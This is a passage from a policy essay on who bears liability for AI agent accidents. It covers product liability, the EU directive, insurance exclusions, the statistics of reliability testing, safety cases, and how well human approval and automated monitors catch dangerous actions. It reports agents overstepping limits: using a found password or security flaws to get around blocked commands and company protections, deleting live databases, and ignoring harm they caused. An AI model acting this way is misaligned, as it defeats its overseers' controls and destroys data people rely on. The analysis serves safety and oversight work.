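Product liability lets victims sue manufacturers with whom they had no contract. American law recognises defects in manufacture, design, and instructions or warnings. A manufacturing defect means one item differs from its intended design, which hardly fits a model that the developer copies exactly. A design claim is more promising, although in many states the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. For the grid agent, the alternative might be a version that refuses to act on data more than five minutes old. A warnings claim could succeed if the developer knew, or should have known, that its model often fails to notice when data is old and did not tell customers. American courts have not settled whether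 software always counts as a product.

### Air Canada and the "risky agent"

One of the best-known cases about an AI system's mistake involved the chatbot on Air Canada's website. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It wrongly told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. When the airline refused to pay, Moffatt took it to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia over a few hundred dollars.

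As the tribunal understood it, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in February 2024 and held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have checked the correct page elsewhere on the website. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

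*Moffatt v. Air Canada* does not bind other courts, and it involved a chatbot that gave advice rather than acting on its own. Still, the decision is a sensible answer to any deployer that tries to blame its agent. The tribunal did not have to consider whether a developer shared the blame, because Moffatt had sued only the airline.

Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose a similar principle for AI generally in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They argue that AI systems lack intentions as humans have them, so laws that depend on intention could leave nobody liable for what the systems do. They would instead judge the people and companies behind an AI system by objective standards, mainly whether they took reasonable care. Under their proposal, a company could not lower its duty of care by replacing an employee with an AI agent.

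Under their proposal, people who use an AI system would answer for its actions much as employers do for their employees, and they could also be liable for putting a badly trained system to work. Those who design and train the system would also have to take reasonable care, as makers of products do, and a warning to customers would not excuse careless design. The essay applies these rules to defamation and copyright, but they suit accidents at least as well.

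It is less clear what reasonable care by a developer would involve. Ayres and Balkin mention thorough testing and continual updates, but a developer cannot test its model with every customer's payroll program. It could test whether the model tends to check before deleting. A court would then have to decide what failure rate makes the design unreasonable, and no accepted figure exists.

Ayres and Balkin also propose that, where the law requires intention, it should presume that an AI system intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions. In the grid case, deaths are a foreseeable result of cutting power in a heatwave, so the agent's mistake might count as conduct that would be murder if a human did it, a category SB 53 lists. The essay does not discuss laws like SB 53, and a presumption designed to make companies pay damages would be poorly suited to deciding which risks a developer has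 to assess. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) prefer to weigh several factors, case by case, to decide whether the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose.

### The new European product liability rules

Victims in the European Union will have an easier claim against developers under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, and its introductory text names AI systems as an example. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, given its foreseeable uses and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it.

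The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which might include the agent's logs, and will presume a defect if the company refuses. It will also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or the causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

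In the blackout case, the families could claim against whoever made the agent and, if the model was defective, against the model's developer as the maker of a component. The power company could also count as a manufacturer if it assembled the agent for its own use. The power company's carelessness would not reduce what the developer owed the families, and no contract could remove their claim. The developer would have a defence if the defect lay in the design of the finished agent and not in the model. It could also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

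The directive does not cover most of what agents have destroyed so far. It covers only damage suffered by individuals, although others can bring claims on their behalf, and it excludes data used for professional purposes.

| Loss, assuming a defective agent caused it | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries in a blackout | Yes |
| Food spoiled in a family's freezer | Yes |
| Family photographs in a deleted home folder | Yes, in principle |
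| A freelance programmer's work in the same folder | No |
| A company's customer database | No |
| A factory's lost production during a blackout | No |

A European company in PocketOS's position would therefore have to rely on its contracts or on national law. The European Commission had proposed the AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had led to the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

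### Contracts and insurance

Developers' contracts usually limit what business customers can recover. OpenAI's business terms in 2025 generally capped each side's liability at the fees the customer had paid over the previous 12 months, and Anthropic's commercial terms had a similar cap. Under such a cap, a small company that pays $200 a month could recover at most $2,400, however much an agent destroyed. Large customers may be able to negotiate better terms. The caps do not bind outsiders, such as people injured in a blackout, who never agreed to them.

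Insurance could cover much of the remaining loss, but insurers are becoming warier. Ordinary business liability policies used to pay for some harm involving AI because they did not mention AI. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, calls this "silent AI". Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses that exclude such harm. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation "arising out of" generative AI. Its definition of generative AI covers any trained model that can create text, images or code, so it would include the model inside almost every agent discussed here.

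These clauses are optional, and nobody yet knows how widely insurers will use them. Carrier Management (2026) quotes a lawyer who expects insurers to adopt them quickly in most kinds of policy, although some may prefer to charge more for covering AI. The chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, has warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026).

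A cyber policy may not help either, because most pay out after a security event such as a break-in, and an agent that deletes a database with its own password has not broken in. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that some insurers may not count an agent's costly decision as a cyber event if the agent worked as designed. The law firm Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) says that existing cyber or property policies may still cover some business interruptions that involve AI. A few companies, including Munich Re and the specialist insurer Armilla AI, sell separate cover for AI errors.

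### Who is responsible for a defect in the model

The protection a victim has depends largely on where the accident happens and what kind of loss it causes.

| Party | Duties before an accident | Who pays afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer in finance or on a main power grid | Detailed and binding, with fines | The deployer bears its own losses, and pays others where it is liable |
| Deployer elsewhere | Mostly a general duty of reasonable care | Usually the deployer, if it has the money or insurance |
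| Software supplier | High-risk duties in the EU from December 2027, if it sells a system for such a use | The supplier for injuries from a defective product; customers' claims are often capped |
| Developer of a general-purpose model | Documentation for companies that build on the model in the EU; otherwise a general duty of care | The developer for injuries if the model was defective; customers' claims are often capped |

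None of the laws in this section requires the developer of a general-purpose model to measure, before release, how often agents built on it make serious errors, and none sets a maximum error rate. Developers have reasons to test, since they might have to pay for injuries and their customers want reliable agents, but they can largely choose what to test and whether to publish the results.

This can be a sensible division of responsibility. A power company knows its grid and can keep an agent away from the circuit breakers, while the developer may not know the agent is running a grid. Regulators for finance and energy also know more about dangerous failures in those industries than a general AI regulator would. Caps on liability also help keep prices down. If a developer had to pay for every lost database, it would charge all its customers more, and customers with good backups would be covering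 the losses of those without them.

The arrangement works much worse when the fault is in a model that thousands of companies share. Suppose the model routinely skips one check, which costs 5,000 companies $20,000 each in a year, or $100 million in total. The developer could fix the fault for $5 million. Each company sees one strange failure and may well blame its own settings. If 2% of them make a claim and each recovers the capped amount of $2,400, the developer pays $240,000, so liability alone gives it little reason to spend $5 million.

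A real developer would have more incentive than that, because it might lose customers and would probably notice a pattern in their complaints. OpenAI investigated the deleted home folders and explained the most common cause, though apparently no law required it to. But insurers also worry about shared faults. Lyons gives the example of a badly adjusted AI inspection system on a production line, which could turn one defective item into thousands of identical claims. Claims Journal reports that some in the industry are discussing exclusions for events where one model causes losses at many organisations at once.

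The present division of responsibility works best where a regulator requires deployers to install barriers that stop an error whatever its cause, as the market access rule does. Most companies that use agents have no such regulator. They should restrict permissions and keep separate backups, but they cannot compare their agent's failures with those at thousands of other companies. The developer is much better placed to do that, but no law described here requires it to do so before releasing a model.

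## What a developer could show about accident risk

Developers test a model for dangerous knowledge by having experts question it as skilfully as they can. If the experts never get useful help with a weapon, that is some evidence that the model cannot give any, though better questioning might have succeeded. But the testers are looking for one ability, and a single success proves that the model has it.

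An agent can make harmful mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder. To show that accident risk is low, a developer would have to show that its agent hardly ever makes them, including in offices and power companies that the developer's staff have never seen. A test with no such mistakes is weak evidence of this unless the test is very long.

### How much testing a rare failure takes

Suppose an agent has the same small chance, *p*, of causing a serious accident on every task, and the tasks are independent of each other. The chance that it completes *n* tasks without an accident is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find an upper limit on *p* with 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

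(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If serious accidents happened on more than 3/*n* of tasks, the chance of completing *n* tasks without one would be less than one in 20. The 130 airline runs that Rabanser and colleagues gave each model could therefore show, at best, that serious accidents happen on fewer than about one task in 43.

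To show that an agent causes a serious accident in fewer than one in a million tasks, a developer needs about three million trials without a serious accident. If one happens during testing, the developer needs about 4.7 million trials to support the same claim. For a popular product whose agents do 100 million tasks a day, a rate of one in a million would still allow 100 serious accidents every day. To show that there would be fewer than one a year, the developer would need about 110 billion trials without one, equal to three years of tasks at that volume.

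Engineers faced this problem when aircraft makers began using software to run flight controls. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running ten copies of it would wait about 114,000 years, on average, to see one failure. They also examined methods that predict a program's future reliability from how quickly testers find and fix its bugs. For one program, finding the last bug that mattered would have taken about 340,000 years.

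Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if someone knows nothing else about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is only a 50% chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. To claim much more than that, they must already have good reasons to trust the program.

A track record is a fairly weak reason to expect a developer's next model to meet a safety target. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, after *n* successes in *n* attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A developer whose last five models all met the target could give the next one a 6/7 chance, or about 86%. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this was probably optimistic for software, because a new product may differ from the old ones in important ways.

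The best-known modern example is driverless cars. In the United States, about 1.09 people are killed per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need 12.5 years to do this. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years.

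In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on an engineering mailing list, one contributor asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Another message pointed out that carmakers take many precautions before a car drives anywhere, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence they already have.

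Both replies apply to agents. A developer can run thousands of copies of an agent at once in simulated offices. At $1 a trial, three million trials would cost $3 million, which a frontier developer can easily afford. Testing for a rate of one in a million is therefore practical, as it never was for the aircraft requirement. Making three million trials that resemble real work is harder.

### Why the trials may count for less

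Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another. Suppose 1% of an agent's real work involves systems unlike any in the tests, and on those systems it causes a serious accident once in 1,000 tasks. Its overall rate is then at least one in 100,000, ten times the limit the developer thought it had shown. More tests on the original systems would never reveal this. Customers also keep finding new uses for a general-purpose agent, so the share of unfamiliar work could grow after release. The developers interviewed for *The Perils of Agency* (2026) similarly worried that established benchmarks might not match the conditions in which their products would run.

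The trials may not be independent either. Three million trials might consist of 3,000 simulated offices with 1,000 runs in each. If the agent's errors depend mostly on the office, for instance on whether a folder has a misleading date, more runs in the same office add little evidence. The developer then effectively has 3,000 trials and can claim only that the rate is below one in 1,000.

The developer also has to detect the accidents. Butler and Finelli point out that checking whether a program's answer is right often takes longer than producing it. Nobody can read three million transcripts, so the developer would need software to grade them. If the grader misses half of the accidents, the upper limit on the accident rate doubles. If the grader is a model that misreads old dates just as the agent does, it could miss every accident caused by that error.

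Evidence about an agent's accident risk becomes less certain when the agent changes. A repair to a program can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to regain full confidence except to run the repaired version for a long time. Agents change far more often than such programs. Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.1 in October 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, and the software supplier and the deployer can each change their own parts too. Some of the evidence surely carries over between similar versions, but it is hard to say how much.

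Real use would supply evidence much faster. At 100 million tasks a day, agents complete three million in about 43 minutes, and these are the tasks that matter. But any accidents would cause real harm. A developer could reduce that harm by releasing a new model to 1% of its users first, which would take three days to reach three million tasks. The developer would still depend on customers to report what went wrong, and a three-day trial would have missed the payroll deletion, which nobody noticed until the end of the month.

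### Proving a limit on the damage

Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing the system around a program so that the program does not need to be extremely reliable. They cited guidelines for the British nuclear industry, under which safety assessments could never assume that critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further reduction in risk had to come from separate protection. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler recommended designing life-critical systems so that their reliability can be analyzed, with few interacting components and failures that are simple to model.

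A developer could prove something about the account an agent uses, or about the backups, instead of about the model. A technician can check that an account cannot delete files by reading its permissions and then trying to delete a file. Ordinary software usually responds the same way every time, so a few tests are informative. The result also holds when the developer updates the model, unless the new model is much better at finding ways around restrictions.

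| Barrier | What it does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Gives the agent's account only the permissions its task needs | The agent finds a key with wider permissions |
| Separate test and live systems | Keeps mistakes in the test copy away from real data | The two systems share a login or a storage volume |
| Delayed deletion | Keeps deleted data recoverable for a set time | Nobody misses the data until that time is over |
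| Independent backup | Keeps a copy that the agent's accounts cannot touch | The copy is old, or nobody has tried to restore it |
| Spending or rate limit | Caps what the agent can pay or change in a given period | The cap is too high, or small errors add up below it |
| Automatic halt | Stops the agent after unusual activity | The first command does all the damage |
| Human approval | Makes a person confirm an action | The person approves without reading |

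Some of these barriers let a developer state a worst case without knowing the agent's error rate. If an agent can refund at most $5,000 a day and an accountant reviews the refunds once a week, the agent can wrongly pay out at most $35,000 between reviews, even if every decision it makes is wrong.

A delay on deletion has to be long enough for someone to notice the loss. A 30-day delay would probably have saved the payroll folder, which a program read every month, but not a folder that the company opened only for its annual accounts. A limit also has to use information that the agent's error does not affect. In the grid accident, a cap on the size of the cut would have failed if it had relied on the same frozen feed as the agent.

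Barriers that rely on the agent to report a problem are less promising. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction to harm, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. The harm was at least partly permanent in 40% of the reports where the outcome was known. People seldom write posts about files they easily recovered, so the true share of permanent harm is probably lower.

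### How well people check an agent's actions

Human approval is the most familiar barrier, but people get worse at it as the requests pile up. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are presumably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show how well users catch dangerous ones. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers and included one plainly dangerous command among the requests in each session. The testers refused only 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which another model reviews each action, blocked 89%.

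Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check its default, and the testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects. But a survey of 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) suggests that careful people have the same problem. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than the others, perhaps because the heaviest users hear of more incidents and also see more approval requests.

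People did better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these extra actions. Some of the extra actions were mild, such as phoning an airport to confirm a flight, so approving them was not always a mistake. But 12 of the 34 people in this group let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet.

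Another group in the experiment set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which postponed the decision until the assistant asked. They then approved most of the unrequested actions, and their block rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who reviewed every action one by one.

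A long history of approvals is also poor evidence that a person trusts the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, attributes some repeated approval to habit, fatigue and the need to keep work moving. It suggests that permission requests should show whether an action is recoverable, which would help a busy person decide which requests to read.

Asking users for approval less often may help more. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its single actions, although they presumably disliked some of the plans for reasons unrelated to safety. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that a sandbox cut approval requests by 84%, because the agent could act freely inside it. If the sandbox is set up correctly, people would have fewer requests to read and could give more attention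 to those involving irreversible actions.

### Multiplying barriers

Several imperfect barriers can together make a serious accident very rare. Suppose a company's agent does a million tasks a year, and on one task in 1,000 it tries to destroy live data by mistake. A restricted account should block the command, a delay should keep anything deleted recoverable, and an independent backup should survive if both fail. The company tests each barrier 300 times without a failure, so by the 3/*n* rule each fails less than about 1% of the time. If each does fail 1% of the time, and the failures are independent:

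permanent losses per task = 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = one in a billion

At a million tasks a year, that rate means one permanent loss in 1,000 years. Showing this by testing the whole system would have taken about three billion trials without a permanent loss. The company needed only 900 tests of the barriers and perhaps a few thousand of the agent.

Now suppose an administrator's password is in a file that the agent can read. The password gives access to the live database, cancels the delay on deletion and controls the backups. When the restricted account blocks a command, the agent looks for another way, and after one error in 100 it finds the password and uses it. All three barriers then fail together:

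permanent losses per task = 1/1,000 × 1/100 = one in 100,000

The company can expect ten permanent losses a year instead of one every 1,000 years. Its 900 tests would not have revealed the problem if they all used the agent's ordinary account. PocketOS had a milder version of this weakness, because one token could delete both the live database and its ordinary backups.

Butler and Finelli warned of the same mistake in aircraft software. Engineers had hoped to make it extremely reliable by having separate teams write three versions of a program and using the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict, because some inputs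 are hard for every programmer to handle correctly. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, concluded that separate versions clearly bring some improvement over a single one.

This matters for agents because a second model often checks their work. *The Perils of Agency* found that many of the controls developers used were built on language models, which may make the same errors as the agent.

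People and models can also miss the same things. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught six of them, or about 5%. If the testers' misses had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a person behind an automated check adds less protection than their average performance would imply.

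The check also does worse on real cases than on the experiment's plainly dangerous commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic advises against using the check in place of careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

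### A safety case for one deployment

The usual way to bring such evidence together is a safety case. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to deploy in a particular environment.

A safety case starts by stating what the system is for and what its boundaries are. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) adds the likely users and a safety goal, such as "no single failure shall cause loss of life". The safety case then divides that goal into smaller claims, with evidence for each.

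*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a safety case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. The case treats harm from code that ends up in the company's products separately from harm by other routes. It lists claims, evidence, what each step of the argument depends on, and "defeaters", facts that would undermine a claim. Its conclusion is that RobotCorp could show the agent is safe to deploy once it has installed the specified controls and collected the evidence, not that the agent is safe to deploy yet. This is meant to help managers decide whether to fund the work.

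For the agent that clears old files from a server, the goal might be that no single error permanently destroys data the company needs. The main claims could look like this:

| Claim | Who should support it | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model rarely tries to delete files that are still in use | Developer | Tests on many kinds of simulated server | A new model version, or an unfamiliar kind of server |
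| When something blocks the model, it stops or asks | Developer | Tests with blocked commands and stray passwords | Instructions that push it to finish at any cost |
| The product records every command | Software supplier | Logs compared with what actually happened | A tool from another company that keeps no log |
| The account can move files but not destroy them | Deployer | The list of permissions, and attempts to break them | Another usable password on the server |
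| Staff will notice a missing file in time | Deployer | Records of how often programs and people use each folder | A folder that the company opens once a year |
| The backup works | Deployer | A full restoration, with the time it took | Backups that share the agent's password |

The developer can state the conditions under which its own claims hold, but it cannot support the deployer's claims. Similarly, a crane maker states a maximum load and leaves the site manager to weigh what the crane lifts. The developer should also tell customers when a new version might invalidate earlier results, and watch for the same error at many companies.

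The claim about blocked commands matters most because the barrier calculation depends on it. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents are designed to look for alternative paths after a refusal. This is often useful, such as when an agent finds a way to finish a job without reading sensitive data. But if an agent responds to a refusal by searching for another password, the three barriers are no longer independent and count as only one. A developer can measure this before release without knowing anything about its customers. It could build 3,000 different simulated offices, leave a password in each, block the agent's commands and count how often the agent uses the password. If the agent never does, the rate in offices like those is probably below one in 1,000.

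*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) says that safety cases for frontier AI need attention throughout a system's life. In this example, a new model, a new tool or a changed password could each invalidate a claim. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* adds that nobody could yet build full safety cases for models much more advanced than those of 2025. Limits on damage partly avoid that problem because they require less understanding of the model, but more capable models could still get around them. OpenAI's agents have already used unknown security flaws to get past the company's protections, so a claim that an agent cannot reach the backups has to account for the model's hacking ability.

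### What the limits cost

Companies buy agents so that work gets done without anyone waiting for it, but most barriers slow an agent down or narrow what it can do. *The Perils of Agency* calls this a central tension, because reducing the risk often meant limiting the autonomy and tool use that made the product an agent. Zhong and colleagues, for example, found reports of sandboxes blocking test suites and software builds. The product then offers to run the command again outside the sandbox, and after enough of these offers people turn the sandbox off. It then gives no protection, even if the safety case relies on it. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks disabled.

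Some barriers, however, interfere very little with an agent's work. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area and leaves the original files untouched until the user accepts the changes. The agent can work without interruption and undo its own mistakes. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time, as often as before, and needed less input from the user. In 11 other tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three.

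Automated checks also seem to cause fairly little disruption, based on their developers' figures. Anthropic's check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of its employees' work, and the agent could usually find another way to continue. Cursor reports that its check interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of chats.

The objection is much stronger for actions that nobody can hold in a temporary area. A company can't recall an email that has reached a customer, and a power cut affects people immediately. A grid agent that has to wait ten minutes for an engineer may be too slow to help with a line that will overload in two. The power company could let the agent cut a small amount of supply at once and require approval for anything larger. This would limit the damage from a frozen feed, but would allow some blackouts that a faster, larger cut would have prevented. The number depends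 on how often lines overload that quickly, which only the power company can find out, from its own records.

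## Reasons for leaving accidents out of frontier duties, and the replies

A developer could measure some of its model's dangerous tendencies before release, but the American frontier laws do not clearly require this for ordinary errors. Long before those laws, Arnold and Toner (2021) warned in *AI Accidents*, a policy brief from a research centre at Georgetown University, that fragile AI could cripple the systems around it, including financial markets, hospitals and power plants.

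The public argument over SB 53 has mostly been about issues other than accidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that considers the law too weak to be a federal standard, objected in November 2025 that nobody systematically verifies what companies publish and that developers who find a catastrophic risk need not reduce it. The group did not object to the list of causes. Some of the reasons for leaving accidents out therefore come from discussions of other subjects, such as a research agenda or AI policy in general.

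### Severity

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind set mistakes aside when choosing topics for technical research on preventing harm severe enough to damage humanity as a whole. They argue that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, works well when there is no adversary, and has already made human mistakes extremely unlikely to cause harm on that scale. They expect it to work about as well on AI. Where there are adversaries, defences have to withstand deliberate attacks, so they should also withstand mistakes. They add that mistakes come from a lack of ability or information, so the many people making AI more capable are already working on the problem.

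Shah and colleagues also point out that nobody can wait for a severe harm to happen before deciding how to prevent it. This is a good reason to put weapons first, because the first engineered pandemic might come without a smaller incident as a warning. Accidents usually happen on a small scale before they happen on a large one, so people can learn from a lost database before an agent runs a power grid.

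The argument about scale is much less useful for deciding what SB 53 should cover. The law's threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured is far below severe harm to humanity, and on one estimate the 2003 blackout exceeded it with no adversary involved. Shah and colleagues say that the good record on human mistakes partly reflects their high threshold for harm.

Their claim about adversaries also has a gap, because many defences against attackers work by keeping out people without authorised access, and an agent usually has a valid account. CrowdStrike's software is a defence against attackers, but the faulty file that caused its 2024 outage came from CrowdStrike itself.

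Shah and colleagues name two settings where a mistake could more plausibly cause severe harm. In military use, competition may push governments to deploy AI despite the danger. In scientific research, an AI system might inadvertently develop something catastrophic. Their example is mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. SB 53 probably covers neither setting. It excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which would include most American military use, and an organism that nobody intended as a weapon may not count as a biological weapon.

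The DeepMind argument also assumes that companies will keep applying safety engineering to AI. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, checking actions before they take effect, and testing systems in settings where the stakes rise gradually. These measures are sensible, but some companies will skip them if nobody requires them. Severity is a good reason to spend more effort on weapons than on accidents, but not to leave out accidents that kill enough people to meet the law's own threshold.

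### Whether the danger is new

The closest thing to an official reason for SB 53's list is in the analysis that California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote for its September hearing. The committee started from the recommendation of a working group set up by Governor Newsom to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI adds to what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. The committee then explained that each listed cause reflects something that used to require expert knowledge. A search engine might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, while a frontier model can put that information together and guide the person through making one.

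On this reasoning, accidents look like an old problem, since software errors such as Knight Capital's were expensive long before companies used agents. But the committee also wrote that frontier models can commit crimes or evade control in new ways because they can operate with little or no human prompting. The same independence makes their accidents new. An agent can decide to delete a customer's database, which a search engine can't do. The marginal-risk test is therefore a reason to leave out ordinary software bugs, but agents' errors seem to pass it.

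### Where the danger lies

A model that can explain how to make a pathogen might explain it to any user, so the developer is the obvious one to prevent that. The danger of a mistaken deletion depends much more on the deployer, which chooses the account the agent uses and the backups that are kept. Newsom raised a related objection when he vetoed SB 1047, saying that the bill did not consider whether a system was working in a high-risk environment or making critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. Business groups later asked for SB 53 to recognise the companies that modify or build on someone else's model.

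The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the Princeton reliability tests, develop this view furthest in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think regulators are mostly right to focus on how organisations use AI rather than how companies develop it. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, notes that they oppose safety laws they consider too aggressive, such as SB 1047, but not laws about harms that AI already causes. They still give both deployers and developers the main responsibility for preventing accidents, and want regulation to fill any gaps.

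Narayanan and Kapoor also apply this reasoning to misuse, which is a problem for anyone who uses it to defend SB 53's list. They argue that a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from a scam. They would put the main defences in email filters and web browsers, and would deal with biological weapons mainly by screening what people buy. If the location of the defences is a reason to leave accidents to deployers, it is also a reason to leave much misuse to other parties. For weapons, defenders of the list can fairly reply that a terrorist may use a chatbot directly, with no deployer in between. That reply is weaker for the crimes in SB 53, which an agent might well commit with access its deployer had given it.

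Automation can also move the source of an error. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* argues that driverless cars shift human error from drivers to programmers rather than removing it, and that the coding errors are harder to deal with because they stay hidden. A model's tendency to treat old files as abandoned is similar, since it exists before any deployer buys the product.

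Deployers may not know what the developer knows, either. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's facial recognition on members of Congress, using the default setting, and the software wrongly matched 28 of them with police mugshots. Amazon replied that police should use a much stricter setting. But Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) report in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that at least one police client said it had not known it needed to change the default.

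Accidents happen in deployers' systems, which is a good reason to make deployers responsible for accounts, backups and approvals. Developers are still responsible for studying how the model tends to behave, because those tendencies reach every deployer.

### Customers as a check

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to provide enough incentive in many cases, because a poorly controlled AI system will make too many errors to be worth buying. Their main example is driverless cars. Waymo had a reputation for caution and became the leader in safety. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its driverless-car unit. Cruise, which was more aggressive than Waymo, fell behind after it lost its licence. They think differences in safety helped cause these outcomes.

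However, customers can punish only the failures they see. Suppose one agent causes a serious accident once in 10,000 tasks and a rival does so once in 100,000, and a typical customer runs 1,000 tasks a year. About 90% of the first agent's customers will have no serious accident that year, compared with 99% of the second's. Most customers would never learn from experience that one product was ten times as dangerous as the other.

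Driverless cars are also a favourable example, because crashes happen in public and a regulator can take away a company's licence. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast them with social media, where it is very hard to attribute a harm to the product and market pressure arguably did too little. They accept that markets often fail without regulation, as they did in mining and meatpacking, because buyers find it hard to judge safety. Agents probably fall between cars and social media in how easily harm can be traced to the product. PocketOS knew which agent had deleted its database, but a company whose agent has been slightly miscalculating invoices for a year may never find out.

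Some of the losses fall on people who did not choose the agent, such as drivers who had booked cars through PocketOS's customers. Insurance could pass some of that cost back. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) suggests that premiums tied to safety standards would reward responsible developers, but adds that in many industries demand for insurance depends on liability rules. Insurance is therefore unlikely to replace those rules.

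Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to make a system prove itself in less critical work before they trust it with important decisions. A careful company would do this, but PocketOS never decided to trust its agent with the live database. The agent got in with a key it had found. The journalist Derek Thompson, explaining Narayanan and Kapoor's view, writes that new technologies normally go through an early period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up. Someone can therefore see AI as a normal technology and still expect a lot of accidents in the next few years.

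Market pressure should be fairly effective at reducing frequent errors that annoy customers, but it will do much less to prevent rare errors that mainly harm other people.

### What a developer can demonstrate

A developer can reasonably object to a duty that it could never show it had met. Raji and colleagues describe a related argument by the legal scholar Bryan Choi that no amount of testing can guarantee that complex software is free of bugs, so it is difficult for a court to decide how much testing is enough. General-purpose AI makes this harder. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) warned that some failures might appear only in real use, so even an informative test of the model would not establish whether a product works.

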